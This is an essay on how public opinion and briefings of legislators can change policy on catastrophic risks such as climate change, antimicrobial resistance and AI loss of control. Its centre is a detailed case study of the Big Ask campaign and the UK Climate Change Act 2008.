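# Public understanding of catastrophic risks as a route to policy change in democracies

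## How public understanding might change policy

Climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the loss of human control over artificial intelligence are catastrophic risks, meaning that each could gravely harm a large part of humanity. They are by-products of things people want, such as electricity, medicine, cheap meat and useful software. Governments can reduce the risks by taxing, restricting or redirecting the activities that cause them. In a democracy, campaigners can get a government to do this in two broad ways. The *public route* is to inform citizens, so that their opinions, votes or protests press politicians to act. The *briefing route* is to inform legislators or their staff directly, without first changing public opinion.

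Antimicrobial resistance (AMR) is the evolution of microbes that survive the drugs doctors and farmers use against them. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, so a drug gradually stops working, even for patients who have never taken it. Loss of control occurs when people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. The main worry is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Scientists can already measure warming and resistance, but a catastrophic loss of control has not happened, and experts disagree about how likely it is.

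The people and companies that create these three risks bear little of the resulting harm. A power company pays for its coal but not for the flood damage its emissions contribute to. A farmer who gives antibiotics to a whole herd has fewer sick animals, while resistant bacteria infect hospital patients elsewhere. An AI developer that releases a more capable system early keeps the revenue, but a disaster would harm everybody.

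Restraint by one party doesn't help much either. If one of a thousand similar farms gives up routine antibiotics, it bears the whole cost and removes about a thousandth of the problem. An AI company that pauses may lose its customers to a rival. Similarly, a country that emits 1% of the world's carbon dioxide pays for all of its own cuts and gets a small share of the benefit. A rule that binds all the competitors at once means that each one's restraint is matched by the others, and only governments (sometimes only several governments together) can make such a rule.

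### The links in each route

Public understanding changes policy through a series of steps, any of which can fail. People become aware of a risk, form an opinion about it, and come to see it as important. Politicians then perceive that opinion and act on it, and their action eventually leads to durable law.

Public awareness of a risk does little to change policy if people don't learn what a government could do about it. For example, someone who learns that antibiotics don't cure colds may stop asking their doctor for them but never think about regulating their use on farms.

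Opinion means taking a side on a policy, but knowledge, belief and worry are easily mistaken for it. Kenny, Geese and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for classifying climate change questions used in public opinion surveys*, sorted the questions from more than 315 questionnaires and found that "climate opinion" is used for all of these, as well as for support for particular policies and several other things. These do not always go together. In Europe, for instance, worry about climate change divides people along political lines more than belief in its human cause does. A poll in which 80% of people accept the science is therefore poor evidence that 80% would accept a carbon tax.

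Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or set priorities, regardless of which side they take. Pollsters usually measure it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. Kenny and colleagues caution that naming a problem requires no sacrifice, so the answer may not show what the person would give up to address it.

A hypothetical constituency shows how a large majority in public opinion can have little effect on an election when few people vote on the issue. It has 42,000 voters, and the sitting member, who opposes stricter rules on farm antibiotics, won by 2,000 votes. Three-quarters of the voters (31,500) favour the rules and 10,500 oppose them. But only 2% of the supporters (630 people) would let the issue decide their vote. Among the opponents, some of whom farm for a living, the share is 4% (420 people). If a third of these committed voters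 on each side could realistically switch between the two leading candidates, the member would lose 210 votes to the challenger and gain 140. Each switch changes the margin by two, so the net loss of 70 votes would reduce the majority from 2,000 to 1,860.

Now let a campaign raise support from 75% to 85%, with the same shares of each side caring enough to switch. The majority falls by 308. If the campaign instead leaves support at 75% and raises the share of supporters who vote on the issue from 2% to 6%, the majority falls by 980. So converting 4,200 people achieves less than a third of what comes from getting 1,260 existing supporters to care more. (Real politicians also think about donors, activists and issues that might blow up later, so the vote count understates the pressure somewhat.)

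Even when an opinion is salient, politicians have to learn about it, which they do through letters, meetings, party members and lobbyists as well as polls. The *perception gap* is the difference between what the public thinks and what politicians believe it thinks. This gap can be wide. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found in 2018 that American politicians thought their constituents were more conservative than they actually were.

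A politician who reads public opinion correctly may still ignore it. Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators mostly follow their own ideology in individual roll-call votes, and that concern about re-election matters much less. Legislators and voters still often agree, because voters tend to elect people who share their general outlook. If this is right, public opinion changes policy more by changing who holds office than by changing the minds of those already there, and a campaign that peaks between elections may achieve little. The last step, durable law, can fail without much notice when a later government repeals the measure or stops funding its enforcement.

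Briefing legislators is a shorter route. Somebody has to get the meeting, the legislator or an aide has to understand and trust what they hear, and one of them has to act on it. But meetings are scarce, aides leave, and industries can usually afford to send more people, more often. Even a convinced legislator may see no reward in acting.

There is still good reason to think briefings could matter, because legislators vote on far more than they can study. In *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress*, Fong examined how they handle this, using US data from 1979 to 2015. The study followed members who joined a committee mid-session because somebody had died, resigned or moved, and who then became knowledgeable about the committee's subject. Colleagues who had often cosponsored the new member's bills (formally signed on as supporters) began to vote with that member more often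 on the committee's bills. Fong estimates that this *cue-taking*, adopting a position because a trusted colleague holds it, accounts for between 5.4% and 31.5% of all voting decisions, and it happens across party lines.

That is a wide range, but even the low end suggests that informing one trusted member can reach several others. A briefing may not be enough, though. Fong's experts had been through months of hearings, and an hour with a campaigner is much less exposure. This is why experiments that offer briefings to legislators at random are useful.

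### Do people just lack facts?

Much campaigning relies on the *information deficit* idea, which holds that people fail to act, or to support action, because they lack facts, and that supplying the facts will persuade them. Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016) suggest in *The lure of rationality* that scientists hold on to this idea partly because their training leads them to believe that the public processes information rationally. The main objection is that knowing more science does not reliably lead people to agree with scientists. Two people can agree on every fact about global warming and still disagree about a fuel tax, because they differ in what they value, whom they trust and how far they drive to work.

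Some communication researchers think their field has pushed this objection too far. Besley, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *A response to: "Does science communication have its goals wrong?"*, point out that the weak relationship is between favourable views of science and textbook knowledge, such as that the Earth goes round the Sun. They see substantial evidence that well-designed messages can, over time, change beliefs and then behaviour if they tell people about risks and benefits, what others do and approve of, whether their own action would work, and whether the source deserves trust. Besley and Yeo, in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think*, extend the claim to one-way communication.

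These are short pieces by people who study persuasion and want others to use their work, but the distinction is sensible. "Antibiotics kill bacteria and not viruses" is textbook knowledge, while "Resistant infections could make your hip replacement dangerous, and this bill would make them rarer" is information about a risk and a remedy. But a change in belief or personal behaviour only gets a campaign through the early links of the public route. The briefing route also relies on a deficit idea, because it assumes that legislators would act if they knew more. A legislator who already knows and has other priorities is no easier to move with facts than a voter is.

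### Events and openings

A *focusing event* is a sudden, widely noticed event, such as a flood or a disease outbreak, that puts a problem on the political agenda. It can do this within a week, even when years of awareness campaigning have failed, because the problem becomes more important to voters and politicians at the same time.

A disaster alone rarely produces a law. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, gives the standard explanation. It describes three largely independent streams: problems that people think need attention, solutions that specialists have been developing (often for years, and often for some other problem), and politics, meaning elections, the national mood and who holds which office. Policy changes when the three meet, in what Kingdon called a policy window. The window closes quickly, and the people who use it,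 whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, are usually those who had a proposal ready.

The American drug law of 1962 shows how a crisis can advance an existing proposal more than a solution to the crisis itself. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years on a bill about the drug industry, and it was going badly when news broke that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. Congress passed the law within months. Its best-known provision required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was that it was unsafe.

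Relying on focusing events to change policy is difficult for slow risks. Antimicrobial resistance provides few such events because it kills patients one at a time, in separate hospitals, and the deaths are attributed to other illnesses. With loss of control of AI, the fear is that the first event large enough to focus attention could also be too large to recover from.

### The public as a thermostat

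Suppose a campaign works and the government acts. Public demand for further action may then *fall*, without anyone having changed their mind. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien set out the reason in a model of American attitudes to government spending (Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*). Let *P\** be the amount of policy the public prefers and *P* the amount it has. The public's relative preference *R*, its appetite for more, is the difference:

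*R = P\* − P*

and so, writing Δ for the change from one year to the next,

Δ*R* = Δ*P\** − Δ*P*.

Public demand for more government action rises when the level people want rises, and falls when the government does more. A thermostat works the same way, keeping the heating on only until the room reaches the set temperature.

Take an invented scale on which 0 is no climate policy and 100 is the strictest imaginable.

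| | *P\** | *P* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| Round 1: a campaign persuades the public | 70 | 40 | +30 |
| Round 1: the government passes a law | 70 | 60 | +10 |
| Round 2: the government passes a second law | 70 | 75 | −5 |

After the first law, demand for more has fallen from 30 to 10, although people want stricter policy than they did at the start. A pollster who asks only whether the government should "do more" will record this as a drop in concern. After the second law, policy is stricter than the public wants, and a party that promises to relax the rules can win support.

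In the thermostat model, public pressure for stronger policy stops once policy reaches the 70 that the public wants, even if scientists think the problem requires 90. To get past 70, campaigners must either raise *P\** again or stop relying on public pressure.

Wlezien tested the model on defence and five social programmes, using surveys that asked whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount. As the model predicts, support for more spending fell after Congress appropriated more and rose after it appropriated less. Wlezien measured policy by money appropriated, which comes before money spent, so an announcement might well reduce demand before it has achieved anything. Wlezien expected this response only where policy is clear and salient to the public. Military budgets make the news every year, but rules on veterinary prescriptions and safety standards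 for AI developers mostly don't, so the public may not notice when the government tightens or loosens them.

### Whose opinion counts?

All this assumes that ordinary people's opinions have some effect. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reported that the average citizen had little or no influence on policy in the United States, while affluent people and organised groups had substantial influence. Gilens had collected survey results on 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002, with estimates of support at different income levels, and had checked whether each change happened within four years. He and Page then put the preferences of middle-income people, those of the affluent and the positions of interest groups into a single statistical model.

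Critics start from the fact that people at the 50th and 90th income percentiles mostly agree. Their support for policies correlates at 0.94, which leaves very little disagreement to analyze. Bashir (2015) re-examined the inferences, and Gilens replied in *Simulating representation* that recomputing the margins of error from 2,000 random redraws of the data gave nearly the same figures. This answers the worry that the estimates were unstable, but it can't show that the model's other assumptions were right.

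*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) is the newest challenge. Its main target is an analysis from Gilens's earlier work, limited to policies on which support among the affluent and the poor differed by more than ten percentage points. In that analysis, support among the affluent predicted whether a policy passed (a coefficient of 0.46), but support among the poor did not (0.02). Enns split the same policies into those the affluent liked more than the poor did and those they liked less. Within each set, policies with more support among the poor were more likely to pass. This pattern disappears when the sets are combined, an example of Simpson's paradox, because the policies the affluent liked more passed more often and also tended to have less support among the poor. When Enns controlled for the difference between the sets, the coefficients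 were 0.31 for the affluent and 0.33 for the poor. Enns also simulated a country in which both groups had equal influence, and Gilens's method still produced coefficients of 0.49 for the affluent and about zero for the poor.

Enns also ran the reverse check, simulating a country in which only the affluent counted, and the corrected method wrongly gave the poor influence there. The apparent refutation therefore fails, because the data cannot settle which income group policy follows. Enns's objection to the 2014 model, a separate analysis, is that its answer depends heavily on how much measurement error one assumes the groups' survey results share, which nobody knows. Enns does find that policy tracked the public as a whole at least as strongly as it tracked business groups. But the public as a whole includes the affluent, so this can't show that everyone else has a separate influence.

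In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens had answered an earlier argument of Enns's by separating influence from agreement. Middle-income people may often get what they want because richer people happen to want it too, which is not the same as having power. The statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether the rich still rule if policies pass more often when the affluent like them better than others do (Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”*). Enns replied that this pattern needn't be an advantage, since it also makes some policies that most affluent people oppose more likely to pass. Enns added that the 90th percentile is roughly a household of two schoolteachers, so findings about that group are not evidence about billionaires.

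Research no longer firmly supports the claim that public opinion is powerless, or the claim that ordinary voters have as much influence as rich ones. Both camps find that organised business is influential, and each of the three risks involves industries that could lose a good deal from regulation.

### Why causes are hard to establish

If a campaign is followed by a shift in the polls and then a new law, the sequence alone does not show that each caused the next. A heatwave may alarm voters and ministers in the same week, moving opinion and policy together without either causing the other. Politicians also shape opinion. When a party leader takes up a cause, many of the party's supporters follow, so the poll that seems to explain the bill may be partly a result of it. Legislators who vote alike may just have similar beliefs and similar districts, which is why Fong needed deaths and resignations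 to separate influence from similarity. Because of the thermostat effect, a successful campaign can also end with lower measured demand for action and look like a failure.

Campaigns report their own successes to funders and others, and they tend to count what they can see, such as signatures, meetings and friendly quotations from politicians. Such quotations are weak evidence of influence, since a minister who had already decided to legislate may still thank the campaigners. Failed campaigns also write fewer reports, so the published record probably overstates how often campaigns succeed.

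Random assignment deals with much of this. In a *field experiment*, researchers randomly choose which people receive something in their normal setting, such as which legislators get a briefing. In a *survey experiment*, they randomly vary what respondents read and compare the answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every respect, including ideology, district and traits nobody measured, so any later difference between them beyond what chance would produce comes from the treatment.

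Randomized experiments usually measure an immediate outcome, such as a survey answer or a cosponsorship, which may not lead to policy change. Most bills with cosponsors never become law. Experiments can also underestimate an effect when people in the two groups talk to each other. If a briefing raises support among briefed legislators from 20% to 30%, and their influence raises support among unbriefed colleagues from 20% to 25%, the comparison shows an effect of five percentage points when the true effect on the briefed legislators was ten. And nobody can randomly assign a flood, a change of government or a ten-year national campaign to half of a set of otherwise identical countries, so evidence for the largest claims about how public understanding changes policy has to come from timing, comparison and documents.

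## The Big Ask campaign and the UK Climate Change Act

The Climate Change Act 2008 legally committed the United Kingdom to cutting its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 80% from their 1990 level by 2050. The environmental group Friends of the Earth came up with the idea for the law and campaigned for it from 2005 under the name the Big Ask. Few campaigns are as good a test of the public route to policy change, because the campaigners wanted one specific thing, counted the people who helped, and got most of what they asked for within three and a half years.

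### One demand

In 2004 climate change was a minor issue in British politics. Emissions had fallen during the 1990s, when power companies switched from coal to gas, and had then levelled out. The Labour government had promised to cut carbon dioxide by 20% by 2010 and was on course to miss that target. It was nervous about the subject because in 2000 hauliers and farmers protesting about fuel prices had caused petrol stations across the country to run out of fuel.

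In *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, Carter and Childs trace the idea for the law to a conversation late that year in a stairwell at Friends of the Earth's London office, between Bryony Worthington, a climate campaigner, and Martyn Williams, who worked on Parliament. Worthington objected that a target for a single year ignores emissions in the years before it. For example, a country that emits 100 units a year might have to reach 80 in year ten. If it cuts by 2 units every year, it emits 890 units over the decade. If it does nothing for nine years and then drops to 80, it emits 980 and still meets its target, and in year eleven it can go back to 100. Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, so the total matters more than the final year. Worthington wanted a series of *carbon budgets*, each limiting total emissions over several years, running to 2050.

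Early in 2005 Williams wrote a two-page draft bill. It required emissions cuts every year (the campaign asked for 3%), an annual report to Parliament, and a reduction in ministers' pay if they repeatedly failed. It didn't specify how to cut emissions. Friends of the Earth didn't even rule out nuclear power, because a row about that would have distracted from the bill.

Greenpeace turned the idea down, though it later changed its mind, and WWF and the bird charity RSPB preferred to wait and see. Friends of the Earth went ahead alone and shut many of its other campaigns to free up staff.

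### Two hundred postcards

Three MPs, one from each main party, introduced the draft bill in the House of Commons in April 2005. The campaign launched publicly in May, fronted by Thom Yorke, the singer of Radiohead. Supporters then sent postcards asking their MP to sign Early Day Motion 178, which called for the law. An early day motion is in effect a petition for MPs. It has no legal force and seldom leads to a debate, but it publicly lists the MPs who support it.

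Campaigners found that about 200 postcards were usually enough to get an MP to sign the motion, so local groups tried to send that many to as many MPs as possible. By May 2006, Carter and Childs report, 100,000 people had sent a postcard and some 300 of the 646 MPs had signed. That autumn, constituents lobbied 620 MPs in person. By November, the campaign had 130,000 supporters, and 412 MPs had signed, including a majority of those in every party. This was the fifth-highest number of signatures for any such motion since 1939.

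Spread evenly, 130,000 people is about 200 per constituency, or roughly 0.3% of the electorate. Friends of the Earth's launch poll found that 73% of the public already thought the government was doing too little, so the campaign did not have to change public opinion. It made the issue salient, which a poll alone does not do, by supplying a small number of people in each constituency who visibly cared.

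The government resisted for over a year. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, rejected the need for a law. David Miliband, who replaced her in May 2006, was also reluctant and considered giving each person a carbon budget instead. On 1 September, David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, appeared with the director of Friends of the Earth to call for a bill, and the Liberal Democrats' environment spokesman backed it the same day. Within six weeks, Miliband announced that the government would legislate.

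Campaigners spent the next two years campaigning over what the bill should contain. The government first proposed a 60% cut in emissions by 2050 and left out international aviation and shipping. In June 2008 more than 80 Labour MPs called for a tougher bill, and that October, on the advice of the new climate committee, ministers raised the target to 80% and agreed to include aviation and shipping. They refused annual targets, which Miliband had called "silly" because one cold winter could make the country miss them. Worthington, whom the government had by then hired to help draft the bill, thought annual targets were a distraction. On 28 October 2008 the Commons approved the bill by 463 votes to 3.

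### How the Act works

The Act sets the target for 2050 and requires the government to set a carbon budget for each five-year period until then. It also created an independent Climate Change Committee, which recommends the size of each budget and reports to Parliament on progress. Friends of the Earth's draft did not include a committee, but Cameron had added one in a model bill in October 2006.

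The government sets each budget about twelve years before it begins, so the ministers who have to meet a budget are rarely the ones who chose it. This is the main way the Act constrains later governments, although a later Parliament can repeal the Act by majority vote, like any other law. While the Act is in force, a government must set the next budget on schedule, have policies for meeting it and explain itself if it falls short. Courts can enforce some of these duties. In 2022 and 2024, in cases brought by Friends of the Earth and others, the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting its budgets were unlawful.

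The committee can only advise, but its advice has been influential. In *Explaining Radical Policy Change*, Carter and Jacobs report that an official told them ministers felt unable to do less than the committee recommended. The Labour government accepted the committee's first carbon budgets in 2009 despite doubts in the Treasury, and the Conservative-led coalition accepted the next one in 2011. Carter and Jacobs also compare the government's 2006 climate programme with its 2009 plan to meet the Act's targets. New measures in the 2006 programme were supposed to save 2–3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, and those in the 2009 plan more than 9 million. Some of that increase was due to the European Union, whose members had agreed their own, stricter targets in 2007.

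### Did the campaign cause the Act?

Neil Carter, a political scientist at the University of York, co-wrote both accounts. He wrote one with Mike Childs, who helped run the Big Ask, and the other with Michael Jacobs, who advised Gordon Brown on climate policy, first at the Treasury and then in Downing Street. The two papers describe much the same events but divide the credit a little differently.

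Carter and Childs argue that Friends of the Earth was a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's sense. It drew attention to the missed targets, had a bill ready, pressed MPs through their constituents, and lobbied the people around Cameron. Miliband publicly credited the group on the day the government announced the bill. That is weak evidence of its influence, but his adviser Tony Grayling said the same in private years later.

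The order of events is better evidence that the campaign shaped the Act. Two environment secretaries in a row did not want a climate law. Miliband had a different idea of his own, and then asked Grayling for a paper on the Friends of the Earth proposal. The resulting Act includes Worthington's carbon budgets. Rising alarm about the climate could explain why the government acted in 2006, but not why it chose this law.

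Party competition is the most serious rival explanation. Everyone Carter and Jacobs interviewed described the "Cameron effect" as critical. Cameron wanted to make the Conservatives look modern and less harsh. He had been to the Arctic to be photographed with huskies, and he needed green policies to support that image. Once the opposition backed a bill, Labour could pass one without being attacked for it, and Miliband could win over doubtful Cabinet colleagues. Miliband said privately, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea". For several years afterwards, each party tried to look greener than the others, which Carter and Jacobs call a "competitive consensus".

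Carter and Childs treat Cameron's support as the campaign's greatest coup, and they may be right. Cameron had reasons to support some green cause even without Friends of the Earth, but the campaign made this one easy to choose because hundreds of MPs already supported it.

The *Stern Review*, a report on the economics of climate change that Brown had commissioned as chancellor, is a less likely reason for the decision to legislate. It came out on 30 October 2006, more than two weeks after Miliband had announced the legislation, so it can't have prompted the decision unless ministers were acting on what they expected it to conclude. The report put the cost of unchecked warming at 5–20% of the world's GDP a year and the cost of preventing it at about 1%. Business groups and all the main parties soon began to talk about a "low carbon economy", and the report may well explain why so few MPs opposed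 the bill in 2008.

Ministers also had their own ambitions. In 2004, before the Big Ask existed, Tony Blair decided to make climate change a theme of Britain's presidencies of the G8 and the EU. Miliband was a possible future prime minister who wanted to get things done quickly. In December 2005, Brown invited environmental groups to Downing Street and urged them to organise a mass campaign to make it easier for the government to act. Carter and Jacobs conclude that ministers helped create the public pressure to which they then responded. The campaign's own effect is hard to isolate because part of the government wanted it to succeed.

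Friends of the Earth's other campaigns offer a rough comparison. It had previously asked constituents to press MPs to support bills on home energy and road traffic, but had achieved much less. From 2008 its sister groups took the Big Ask to seven other European countries. In Hungary more than 400 civil society groups supported a draft climate law, but the government dropped it shortly before the 2010 election. Several European countries passed climate laws in the following decade, though Carter and Childs do not claim that the campaigns were responsible. The groups abroad were smaller, the financial crisis had begun, and voters in countries that use party lists may have no local MP to lobby.

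So the method also needed a favourable moment. The campaigners' plans suggest how much the moment helped. In late 2004 they hoped to sign up 15,000 people by the end of 2007 and to have a strong law by 2010, and they reached both goals early. Britain would probably have adopted stronger climate policies in those years even without the campaign, but Friends of the Earth most likely decided what form they took and got them written into law sooner and more firmly than ministers would have chosen.

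Voters in general played a smaller part in this than the phrase "public pressure" suggests. Between mid-2007 and mid-2010, only 5–10% of people named the environment as one of the main issues facing Britain. Carter and Jacobs think the parties were competing for a reputation and responding to campaign groups rather than trying to win a large block of votes.

### What MPs heard from voters

Rebecca Willis, a researcher at Lancaster University, conducted 23 interviews with current and former MPs between 2016 and 2018, which she reported in *Building the political mandate for climate action* (Willis, 2018). The MPs described almost no pressure from voters to act on climate change. One said, "I can't remember the last time I was asked about climate change", and another had spoken to voters on thousands of doorsteps without ever discussing it. What pressure there was came from a small group of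 vocal constituents, mostly affluent, educated people in cities.

The sample makes this more persuasive. Willis describes the first 14 interviews in *How Members of Parliament understand and respond to climate change*. Six were with Conservatives, six with Labour politicians and two with Liberal Democrats. Willis did not approach known climate sceptics, and already knew most of the people who agreed to talk from running workshops for MPs. If even these politicians heard nothing from voters, the rest are unlikely to have heard more. (Some of them may have misjudged what voters privately thought, but they would know whether anybody had raised the subject.)

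An MP who wants to act on climate change when constituents haven't asked for it has to find a reason they will accept. Willis sorts these reasons into four kinds. Some MPs argued that the whole world would benefit, which is true but does not interest many constituents. One who represented a flood-prone area talked about floods, although cutting emissions locally does little to prevent them. Most commonly, MPs pointed to practical local benefits such as renewable energy projects or better transport. A sizeable minority promoted policies they privately valued for the climate without mentioning it. One of them left carbon emissions out of the case for a public transport scheme, expecting "a rolling of eyes". Willis considers this last approach self-defeating, because policies that nobody connects with climate change do nothing to build support for later climate policies.

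Worry about their reputations also kept MPs quiet. One MP who campaigned on the climate felt that colleagues saw them as a "freak" and that speaking out limited an MP's career. Newer MPs in marginal seats worried about becoming known for a single subject and thought only those with safe seats could take that risk.

Some of the interviewees had been in Parliament when the Act passed. Willis blended interviews into composite characters to protect identities, and one of them is an ex-minister drawn from four Labour politicians. This ex-minister voted for the Act but remembered it "going on in the background", behind terrorism, tax and smoking in public places, and called the MPs who had worked on it "the obsessives". Memories from eight years later are not very reliable, but these don't suggest heavy pressure from voters. Two hundred postcards could persuade an MP to sign a motion without making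 much of an impression.

MPs became more outspoken after 2018, amid mass climate protests and record heat. Willis and Steve Westlake interviewed 15 of them for a follow-up study, summarised in Lancaster University's *Lancaster research shows UK politicians shifting from 'stealth' to 'pragmatism'*. Most now supported climate action openly, but they were still wary of measures that affected people's daily lives, such as driving less or replacing gas boilers. The researchers called the consensus fragile.

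### Keeping the law

MPs agreed less than the vote of 463 to 3 suggested. A July 2008 survey found that a third of Conservative MPs were not convinced that humans were changing the climate. In January 2010, 141 would-be MPs ranked reducing Britain's carbon footprint last among 19 priorities. Matthew Lockwood, who studies energy policy, cites both surveys and warned early on that the Act was less secure than it looked. When the *Daily Telegraph* called for the Act's repeal in 2013, he wrote in *Is the Climate Change Act safe?* (Lockwood, 2013) that "politics always trumps law", in reply to those who thought the Act had settled the matter.

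The campaign had broken up by then. Other teams at Friends of the Earth had given up staff and money for the Big Ask and wanted them back, and the organisation moved on to rainforests, the food chain and bees. Carter and Childs, one of whom worked at Friends of the Earth, regret that the organisation found no equally attractive campaign to keep its new supporters involved.

For ten years this did not seem to matter. In 2018, 131 MPs asked the Conservative prime minister, Theresa May, for a stricter target, and in 2019 her government replaced the 80% cut with *net zero* by 2050, which requires the country to remove at least as much greenhouse gas as it emits. But the agreement between the parties began to weaken under a later Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak. In early 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservatives' new leader, abandoned the net zero target, and that October she promised to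 repeal the whole Act if her party won the next election. May called this a "catastrophic mistake" (Wingate, 2025, *Badenoch defends vow to ditch climate law branded 'catastrophic mistake' by May*). Reform UK, a populist party to the Conservatives' right, had already promised to scrap net zero.

The party competition that had produced the Act was working against it by 2025. In 2006 the Conservatives were competing with Labour to look green, but now they were competing with Reform for voters who distrust climate policy. In *The political sustainability of climate policy revisited* (2025), written for the University of Sussex, Lockwood noted that the Conservatives and Reform together had 48% in the polls. He thinks that agreement between the parties had protected the Act, whereas some observers had credited the Act with maintaining that agreement. The timing favours Lockwood's view, because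 the Act's provisions were still in place when the Conservative leadership changed its mind and did not prevent the change.

Lockwood explains the weakness through *policy feedback*, the way a policy strengthens or weakens its own political support. A state pension creates millions of pensioners who will punish a government that cuts it. The Climate Change Act created targets and a committee of experts, and few voters would notice if either disappeared. Supporters point to green jobs, but the change will mostly make existing jobs greener, and trade unions complain that the new jobs are less unionised and have worse conditions. Households are still paying for older subsidies through their bills, and gas power stations still set the wholesale price of electricity much of the time, which limits the support that cheap wind and solar power should win.

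Some of this follows from how the campaigners won. Carter and Childs list among the Big Ask's strengths that it imposed no immediate costs on anyone and took no position on how to cut emissions. Nearly every MP could therefore vote for it, including many who later disliked the wind farms, but the arguments over who pays and who benefits came only after the campaign had ended. A small number of active supporters and a party leader who needed a cause were enough to get the law passed, but keeping it takes a large group of people who would lose something they value if it were repealed, and who vote accordingly.

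In June 2026, with conflicts abroad putting pressure on energy supplies, the Act required the Labour government to set a carbon budget for 2038–2042. Ministers kept the net zero goal and chose a cut of 87% from 1990 levels, as the Climate Change Committee had recommended in 2025. The Commons approved it comfortably with Liberal Democrat and Green support, while the Conservatives and Reform opposed it, according to *'A decisive moment'* (Holder, 2026). Without the Act, a government worried about energy prices could have put the decision off.

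Opposition to the Act has not softened. The Commons timetable for 2 September 2026 listed a motion from the Conservative MP Andrew Bowie to introduce a repeal bill, under a procedure that rarely produces a law. In October the shadow chancellor, Andrew Griffith, once the Conservative government's "net zero business champion", attacked the targets as harmful. Later that month the chancellor, John Healey, announced a "new course on energy" centred on keeping bills low, as Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026) reported. Lower bills are one of two things Lockwood thinks could save the Act, along with an alliance with the unions over jobs. The next general election is due by August 2029.

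## Does climate policy follow public opinion?

The Big Ask is only one case. Researchers compare several countries over many years to see whether politicians usually respond to public opinion on climate change. They try to measure *responsiveness*, the degree to which policy changes when opinion changes. This is hard because pollsters in most countries did not regularly ask about climate policy until recently.

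### Six countries, sixteen years

Schaffer, Oehl and Bernauer (2021), in *Are policymakers responsive to public demand in climate politics?*, got around the lack of polls by using newspapers. They took two papers in each of six rich democracies (the United States, Canada, Germany, Switzerland, Italy and Spain) from 1995 to 2010. Coders looked for claims, meaning statements by people or organisations that wanted more climate protection, less of it or no change. They left out statements by members of the government. The measure of opinion, *O*, is

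*O* = (claims for more action − claims for less) / all claims,

which is +1 if every claim favours more action, 0 if the two sides are equal and −1 if every claim is against. Salience is the share of all the papers' articles that covered climate change.

For policy, they counted the new national measures each country adopted each year. These could be taxes, tax breaks, regulations, labels or subsidies, aimed at any of six targets, such as renewable energy, public transport or buildings. The yearly count ranged from 0 to 16. Their statistical model, in outline, is

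new policies = *a* + *b* × (last year's *O*) + *c* × (change in *O* since last year) + other factors.

In the simplest version *b* is 4.33 and *c* is 4.50. Suppose 70% of claims favour more action one year and 30% favour less, so *O* is 0.4. The next year the split is 80 to 20, and *O* is 0.6. The model predicts 0.2 × 4.50 = 0.9 extra policies, or about one. If opinion stays at the new level, the model predicts nearly as many extra policies in the following year. Adding salience, the economy and other factors gives values of *c* between 4.5 and 6.4, which changes the first prediction to between 0.9 and 1.3 extra policies.

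One extra policy is a real but modest response. The simplest version of the model explains about 10% of the variation in the policy count, and its predictions are typically off by three or four policies.

Heavier news coverage had a less consistent effect than opinion did. Schaffer and colleagues then ran a stricter test, matching claims about each target to policies on the same target. Claims about buildings predicted rules about buildings in particular, which would not happen if governments were only responding to a general green mood. In this test, more coverage helped only when opinion was also moving towards action, as one would expect if politicians respond to issues that are both popular and prominent.

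The party in power mattered as well. Other things being equal, the model predicts that a cabinet made up entirely of left-wing parties would adopt about four more climate policies a year than one with none. A swing in the newspapers from evenly divided to unanimous would have roughly the same effect. This fits Matsusaka's view that voters influence policy largely by choosing who governs. The figures for opinion may therefore understate the public's total influence, since they leave out any effect opinion had through changes of government.

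The result needs careful interpretation because the claims came mostly from people and groups that newspapers quote. They included a call by the US National Academies of Science to cut emissions, reported in the *New York Times* in 2010, and opposition to a wind farm off Cape Cod from local politicians, Native American tribes and business operators. Governments that respond to such claims may be responding to organised groups rather than voters, which is the distinction Gilens and Enns were arguing about. Schaffer and colleagues reply that politicians treat what they read in the papers as public opinion. Only the United States had a long enough run of polls to compare with the newspaper measure, and there the measure followed the polls reasonably well.

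The order of events is also uncertain. The coders ignored claims made after a policy had passed, but governments often spend a year or more preparing a law, and companies and campaigners argue about it throughout. Claims can therefore rise before a law passes but after ministers have decided on it. International events such as the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting emissions, could have influenced both the newspapers and the ministers. Schaffer and colleagues refer only to "potential causal effects".

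The sample is small. The study had 89 usable observations from sixteen years of data on six countries, and six countries are too few for its method of calculating margins of error to be very reliable. Its policy count also gives an energy label for fridges the same weight as a tax on fuel. In Italy, claims for action fell suddenly in 2008, after the country had adopted many policies in 2007. This looks like the thermostatic effect, which would make opinion seem less influential than it was.

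A more tentative finding is that the level of opinion on a target clearly affected policy in countries with winner-takes-all elections, such as the United States and Canada, but had very little effect under proportional representation. This may help explain why the Big Ask campaign struggled in other European countries. But with so few countries, something else peculiar to North America could explain the difference.

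Newer research is much broader, but much of it is unpublished. Tai, Cao and Solt's working paper, *How Does Public Opinion Affect Climate Change Policies?*, combined differently worded surveys to estimate public concern in each country and year from 1992 to 2022. Across 85 countries, more concern went with more climate policy, and the same was true among rich countries alone. This is a useful check on the newspaper study because it measures what ordinary people told pollsters. But concern and policy could rise together for other reasons, such as growing wealth or a run of bad floods.

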